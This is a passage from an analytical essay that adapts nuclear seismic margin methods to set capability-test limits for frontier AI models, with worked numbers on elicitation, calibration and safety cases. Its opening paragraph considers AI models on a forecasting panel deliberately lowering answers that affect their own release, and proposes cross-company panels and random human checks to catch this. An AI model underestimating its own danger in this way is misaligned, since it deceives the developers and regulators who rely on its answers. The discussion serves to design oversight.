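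Hiding the models' names would make it harder for a model to recognise itself, but the benchmark predictions in *Scalable Delphi* were accurate because of the names. The analyst would have to replace the names with detailed test results, and a capable model might recognise itself from those.

Deliberate underestimation would be harder to catch, because a model could answer every seed question honestly and lower only the answers that affect its own release. Staff who estimate the danger of their employer's model have a similar conflict of interest, and developers handle it by bringing in outsiders. An AI panel could likewise include models from other companies and older, less capable models. After the panel has finished, a random sample of the target questions could also be drawn for human experts to answer, so that no model could predict which of its answers would be checked.

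## Turning an elicited distribution into a margin

Once a panel of people or AI models has produced a distribution, the developer has to turn it into a limit on test results. Nuclear engineers take a similar step when they decide how much shaking a reactor must withstand. AI developers can use much of the same arithmetic, although they lack the engineers' earthquake records and shaking-table tests.

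### From the hazard curve to a design earthquake

Engineers start from the mean hazard curve, the weighted average of all the curves in a study's logic tree. They read two values from it: a₄, the shaking with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, and a₅, the stronger shaking with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000. Under the NRC's *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion* (2007), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.208, they then calculate

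design motion = a₄ × DF

DF = the larger of 1 and 0.6 × R^0.8, where R = a₅/a₄

DF is the design factor and R is the slope ratio. The NRC's target is a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that shaking begins to deform an important part of the plant permanently. Engineers can design for shaking that is more frequent than that because parts built to the code have reserve strength. If the hazard curve is steep, shaking only a little stronger than a₄ is much rarer, and the reserve is enough. If R exceeds about 1.9, the reserve is too small and DF rises above 1. The formula assumes that the hazard curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. That assumption fails when R exceeds 4.2, and engineers may then use 45 percent of a₅ instead.

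The NRC's *Staff Assessment of Updated Seismic Hazard Information* (2023) gives figures for the Vogtle plant in Georgia. For vibrations of one cycle per second, a₄ is 0.387 g and a₅ is 0.827 g, so R is 2.13 and

DF = 0.6 × 2.13^0.8 = 1.10

The design motion is therefore 0.426 g. At ten cycles per second, R is only 1.81 and the formula gives 0.97, so engineers use a factor of 1.

### From the design earthquake to the plant's capacity

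Engineers also need to know how much shaking each part can survive. They describe this with a fragility curve, which gives the chance of failure at each level of shaking. The curve has a median capacity A_m, the level of shaking at which the part is as likely to fail as to survive, and two measures of spread on a logarithmic scale. β_R covers random variation between earthquakes, and β_U covers the engineers' uncertainty about the median.

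From these they calculate the shaking at which they have 95 percent confidence that the chance of failure is at most 5 percent. The industry calls this the HCLPF capacity, for "high confidence of low probability of failure":

A_HCLPF = A_m × exp[−1.65 × (β_R + β_U)]

In a sample curve from Salmon and Whittaker (2015), in *Including Correlated Failure Modes in Seismic Fragilty Analysis*, the median is 0.47 g, β_R is 0.23 and β_U is 0.20. The HCLPF capacity is then 0.23 g, about half the median. A shortcut combines the two spreads and finds the shaking at which the part fails 1 percent of the time:

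A_HCLPF = A_m × exp(−2.33 × β_C), where β_C = √(β_R² + β_U²)

This also gives 0.23 g. To find the capacity of a whole plant, analysts list the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core. A sequence that requires several parts to fail has the capacity of its strongest part, and the plant has the capacity of its weakest sequence. For new standard designs, the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance on Implementation of a Probabilistic Risk Assessment-Based Seismic Margin* requires a plant capacity of at least 1.67 times the peak acceleration of the design earthquake. A plant limited by the sample part could meet this only if its design earthquake peaked at 0.14 g or less.

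The hazard and fragility curves together give the yearly chance of failure. If the hazard curve H(a) is a straight line on logarithmic axes with slope −n,

yearly chance of failure = H(A_m) × exp(n² × β_C² / 2)

At Vogtle, n is 1/log₁₀(2.13), or about 3.04. Suppose a part has a 1 percent chance of failing at the design motion of 0.426 g, and β_C is 0.4. Its median capacity is then 1.08 g, and its yearly chance of failure is about 0.9 in 100,000, close to the NRC's target.

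### What engineers can measure

Expert judgment enters this calculation at several points. The hazard curve comes from a SSHAC study. At Vogtle, NRC staff also weighted three descriptions of the ground under the plant at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The methods for calculating HCLPF capacity came from an expert panel's recommendations, according to *Assessment of seismic margin calculation methods*.

But measurements limit how far off these judgments can be. At Vogtle, engineers had drilled to 408 metres and measured how fast waves travel through each layer. Manufacturers can shake a pump or a relay until it fails, and the NRC accepts results from similar equipment if the applicant shows that they apply.

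An AI developer has neither kind of data. Its hazard curve would show how likely the model is to reach each level of ability before the next test, and its fragility curve would show how likely serious harm is at each level. Past test scores give some evidence about growth in ability. Uplift trials are the closest equivalent to shaking-table tests, but they cover only part of the path from a test score to harm.

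### A worked margin for AI

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer measures its model's time horizon on hacking tasks and has set a threshold of 40 hours. It tests every six months. A panel estimates that the model's time horizon will grow by a median factor of 2 between tests, with a 95th percentile of 4. The developer will accept a 5 percent chance of passing the threshold unnoticed, so

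highest acceptable test result = threshold / 95th percentile of growth = 40 / 4 = 10 hours

A model that tests above a quarter of the threshold needs the stronger safeguards now. To work out what happens if the panel is wrong, the developer needs the whole distribution. A lognormal curve, on which the logarithm of growth follows a bell curve, fits the panel's two numbers if the logarithm has a standard deviation of

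σ = ln(4/2) / 1.645 = 0.42

The table shows what happens if the developer allows 10 hours and the panel has made a mistake.

| Panel's mistake | True 95th percentile of growth | Chance of passing the threshold | Result that would keep the chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5% | 10 hours |
| Its 90% ranges hold the truth only half the time | 10.8 | 25% | 3.7 hours |
| The true median is 3, with the same σ | 6 | 25% | 6.7 hours |
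| Both | 16.3 | 39% | 2.5 hours |

A median that is a third too low makes the nominal 5 percent as inaccurate as severe overconfidence does. Discussions of calibration can obscure this because they usually focus on the width of the ranges.

One extreme expert can also change the margin greatly. Suppose four experts give the distribution above and a fifth expects a median growth of 8, with the same σ. In an equally weighted pool, the 95th percentile rises from 4 to 10.6, so the limit falls to 3.8 hours. If the developer treats the fifth expert as an outlier and gives them a weight of 1 in 100, the 95th percentile is 4.2. The five answers don't show which limit is right. The developer should therefore choose the weighting rule before seeing the answers, because otherwise it could pick whichever rule allows its model to pass.

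### Ratios, scores and several thresholds

A rule that a model must test at "a quarter of the threshold" makes sense for a time horizon, which has a true zero, but may mean very little for a test score. *CRAB-H* (2026), a proposal for certifying healthcare robots, makes a related objection to defining a margin as demonstrated ability minus required ability. Subtraction assumes that equal steps on the scale mean the same thing, which ratings such as 1 to 5 don't guarantee.

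The developer can avoid the problem by asking experts for percentiles of the next result. If a model solved 52 hacking exercises and the experts' 95th percentile for its next result is 71, the model fails a threshold of 60, regardless of how much capability one exercise represents. Converting the scores to another scale would change the gap between the model's score and the threshold, but not the chance that the next result crosses the threshold.

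*CRAB-H* also objects that subtraction lets a surplus in one ability make up for a shortfall in another. A robot that navigates well is still unfit to lift patients if it can't detect falls. Likewise, a wide margin on biological weapons should not excuse a narrow one on hacking. Risk also grows with the number of thresholds. With three independent thresholds and a 5 percent chance of crossing each, the chance of crossing at least one is 14 percent. Salmon and Whittaker found a similar effect in nuclear parts that can fail in two ways. When the two capacities were close and only weakly correlated, counting only the weaker one captured as little as 76 percent of the yearly chance of failure.

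### Hidden ability and an uncertain threshold

A margin has to cover more than growth. Suppose the panel also judges that better tools would reveal 1.3 times the measured ability at the median and 2 times at the 95th percentile. Its median estimate of the dangerous level is 40 hours, but it sees a 5 percent chance that the level is below 20.

Multiplying the worst cases would give 20 / (4 × 2) = 2.5 hours, but all three are unlikely to happen together. If they are independent, the developer can combine them in the same way as engineers combine β_R and β_U:

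limit = 40 / (2 × 1.3) × exp[−1.645 × √(σ_growth² + σ_hidden² + σ_threshold²)]

With spreads of 0.42, 0.26 and 0.42, the limit is 5.3 hours. Treating the threshold as exact, while still allowing for growth and hidden ability, raises the limit to 6.8 hours. A margin that allows only for growth would be almost twice as permissive as one that allows for all three.

The independence assumption is questionable because a new training method might both speed up growth and make existing tests miss more of a model's ability. The answer would then lie between 2.5 and 5.3 hours, and the panel would also have to estimate the correlation.

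### Testing more often

A developer can also use a smaller margin by testing more often. In the table, growth in one month is unrelated to growth in the next, and the model starts each period at the limit.

| Time between tests | 95th percentile of growth | Limit with a 5% chance per period | Limit with a 5% chance per half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.0 | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 3 months | 2.3 | 17 hours | 16 hours |
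| 1 month | 1.5 | 27 hours | 24 hours |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because twelve monthly periods with a 5 percent chance each could add up to 46 percent over a year. Even by that comparison, monthly testing more than doubles the limit. It also relies less on the panel, since experts' forecasts are likely to be off by less over one month than over six.

Frequent testing helps less if the developer can't act quickly on the results. If installing stronger safeguards takes two months, the panel has to forecast growth over three months even when tests are monthly. A new training method could also quadruple a model's time horizon in a single step, so the developer should test after each such change and before wider use, even if no test is scheduled.

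*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer on both points. The company says it runs evaluations often enough to keep a "safety buffer", but does not describe the buffer or explain how it chooses the frequency. It also promises to test when it sees meaningful new capabilities, but by then capabilities may already have jumped too far for its safeguards.

### Correcting for past overconfidence

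If a panel's past ranges were too narrow, the developer can widen its new ones. Let c be the share of past 90 percent ranges that held the truth, and z the number of standard deviations on either side of the middle of a bell curve that contain a share c. The correction is

corrected 95th percentile = median × (stated 95th percentile / median)^k, where k = 1.645 / z

If half of the ranges contained the true value (c = 0.5), z is 0.674 and k is 2.44, so the adjustment raises the stated percentile from 4 to 2 × 2^2.44 = 10.8. If 70 percent of the ranges had contained the true value, the adjusted percentile would be 6.0.

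A short record makes this correction very unreliable. If five of ten past ranges contained the true value, the 95 percent confidence interval for c runs from 19 to 81 percent, and the corrected percentile could be anywhere from 4.7 to about 250. If 20 of 40 did, it would lie between 6.6 and 27. These intervals also assume that the questions are independent, which is rare in AI.

If half the ranges missed and the truth was above the range in every miss, the panel's ranges could be the right width but centred too low. In the example, the true median would then be 4, and a model tested at 10 hours would have a 50 percent chance of passing the threshold, twice the chance under simple overconfidence. An analyst should therefore count misses above and below separately. Experts have mostly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks but overestimated its effects in some trials, so the analyst also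 needs a separate record for each kind of question.

A correction for overconfidence can easily count the same error twice. Pooling already offsets some of the individual experts' overconfidence, so the analyst should base the correction on the pool's track record rather than the individual experts'. Experts who have seen their past misses may already have widened their ranges, and those who expect a correction may narrow theirs to cancel it.

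A correction is easiest to defend when the same panel has answered dozens of similar questions and the analyst fixed the formula beforehand. With less evidence, it is better to show the decision-maker the margin both with and without the correction. The developer could also set a minimum spread, as NRC staff did at Vogtle. To capture enough uncertainty, they required a logarithmic standard deviation of at least 0.15 for the ground's effect on earthquake shaking, which puts the 95th percentile at least 28 percent above the median. An AI developer would probably need a much larger minimum, which it could base on the errors of past forecasts.

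### Who chooses the percentile

The experts' knowledge of AI doesn't qualify them to decide that a 5 percent chance of passing a threshold is acceptable. Whether it is acceptable depends on how bad the harm would be, what the safeguards cost and who pays. In the nuclear case, seismologists estimate the hazard, while the regulator approves the target of 1 in 100,000. Touzet and colleagues deliberately leave risk tolerance to policymakers. They describe one arrangement in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. The EU Code requires a margin but lets each company decide what risk is acceptable.

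Early safeguards are worth having when the chance of passing the threshold exceeds c/L, where c is their cost and L is the expected loss from passing it without them. Suppose the safeguards cost $100 million and the loss would be $10 billion. Society should then accept a chance of at most 1 percent, but a company that expects to pay only a tenth of the loss would accept up to 10 percent.

| Percentile | Required margin if the panel's ranges are right | Required margin if its 90% ranges hold the truth half the time |
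|---|---|---|
| 90th | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| 95th | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| 99th | 5.3 | 22 |
| 99.9th | 7.4 | 48 |

Society's choice of percentile would require a margin of 5.3, and the company's only 3.4. But mistakes about the panel's calibration matter even more than this choice. An overconfident panel's 99th percentile gives a smaller margin than a correctly calculated 90th percentile would. The higher percentiles also depend heavily on the lognormal shape, because the panel gave no number beyond the 95th.

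Setting a margin also requires deciding how cautious to be when the test result is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards when the lower confidence bound on a model's rate of completing a 32-step simulated break-in exceeds zero. With the exact method they use, a single success raises the bound above zero. A model that fails all ten attempts would not trigger the rule, although its true success rate could be as high as 31 percent. A rule based on the upper bound would be more cautious, but the developer would have to run many more attempts to show that a weak model is safe.

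### Elicited confidence in a safety case

A margin often forms part of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to express confidence in such an argument as a probability. They used part of a published safety case template for cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days.

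The claim rests on seven components. Three concern monitoring, revision of the safety case and the emergency shutdown, and the other four are assumptions that connect the evidence to the conclusion. If all seven must hold and they are independent, the confidence in the claim is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

A more cautious method adds up the doubts and gives a lower bound, even when the components are related:

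P ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]

Barrett and colleagues assumed, for illustration, that the evidence supported the three main components with probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. With their values for the other four, the first method gave a confidence of 0.2 and the second gave zero. To reach a confidence of 0.95 by either method, each of the seven components would need a probability of about 0.993.

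The worked margin leaves a 5 percent chance of passing the threshold, which is all the doubt a 95 percent safety case allows, so every other component of the case would have to be certain. For 99.3 percent confidence of staying below the threshold, the required margin rises from 4 to 5.6, or to about 25 if the panel is as overconfident as in the example.

Barrett and colleagues suggest using a Delphi panel of AI models to estimate probabilities for individual components. They tested one with 50 simulated experts in 40 roles, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The experts answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 percentage points. On 100 Metaculus questions whose answers were already known, the panel's probabilities were less extreme than those of the site's human forecasters and better calibrated. The panel was somewhat more likely to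 be wrong on questions where the simulated experts disagreed more, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.053).

The test offers little support for a figure like 99.3 percent. A panel that stops when answers are within about 10 points of one another can't reliably distinguish 99.3 from 95, and a panel that avoids extreme probabilities may rarely reach either. The method also gives more weight to simulated experts whose answers change least between rounds, which rewards consistency regardless of accuracy. To show that components rated at 99.3 percent hold that often, an analyst would need about 430 independent components with known outcomes and no failures.

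Barrett and colleagues acknowledge much of this difficulty. They call it an open question whether anyone can reach the confidence needed for catastrophic harms, but say that trying to produce the numbers improves the safety case. Independent arguments could help. If either of two arguments is enough to establish a claim and each has an 80 percent chance of being sound, the claim has 96 percent support. The developer could also put the probability into the claim itself, such as "the chance of passing the threshold before the next test is at most 5 percent." That is easier to defend than claiming it won't happen, although somebody still has to judge how reliable the 5 percent is.

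### A judged margin or none

Even a poor margin can be much better than none. In the worked example, the panel gives a model that tests just below 40 hours a 95 percent chance of passing the threshold within six months. Requiring the model to test at 10 hours reduces this to 5 percent. Even if the panel is as overconfident as in the table, the margin reduces the chance from 75 to 25 percent. A developer who refuses to quantify the margin still has to decide whether to release the model, but gives others no number to check against the next result.

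The argument against giving a precise figure is that readers may trust it more than the evidence deserves. With ten past questions, the margin of 10.8 could have been 4.7 or 250, yet it looks like a measurement. Anterola and colleagues calculated that to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut the exposure from a model capable of complete break-ins to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access. They call the figure illustrative, and the uncertainty in their estimate of worldwide cybercrime losses alone ($500 billion, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion) could move it to between about 0.75 and 7.5 percent. A reader who saw only "1.5 percent" might treat it as an engineering tolerance.

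Using a number can also give a company more ways to reach the answer it wants. Suppose the model tests at 12 hours, just over the limit of 10. It would pass if the company used the 88th percentile, raised the threshold to 48 hours or left one pessimist off the panel. Each choice might look reasonable on its own. Fixing the panel, the percentile and the formula before the test removes most of this freedom. Publishing the margin under several assumptions makes the effect of the remaining choices easier to see.

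Some protection can come from rules that don't depend on the estimate. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilistic estimates with fixed requirements. American reactors must be able to withstand a peak acceleration of at least 0.1 g at the foundation, even where the hazard curve gives a lower figure. An AI developer could similarly decide that no model may test above half the threshold without stronger safeguards, and allow the panel to lower that limit but not raise it. If a confident panel put the 95th percentile of growth at 1.3, its margin would allow a model that tests at 31 hours, but the fixed rule would keep the limit at 20 hours.
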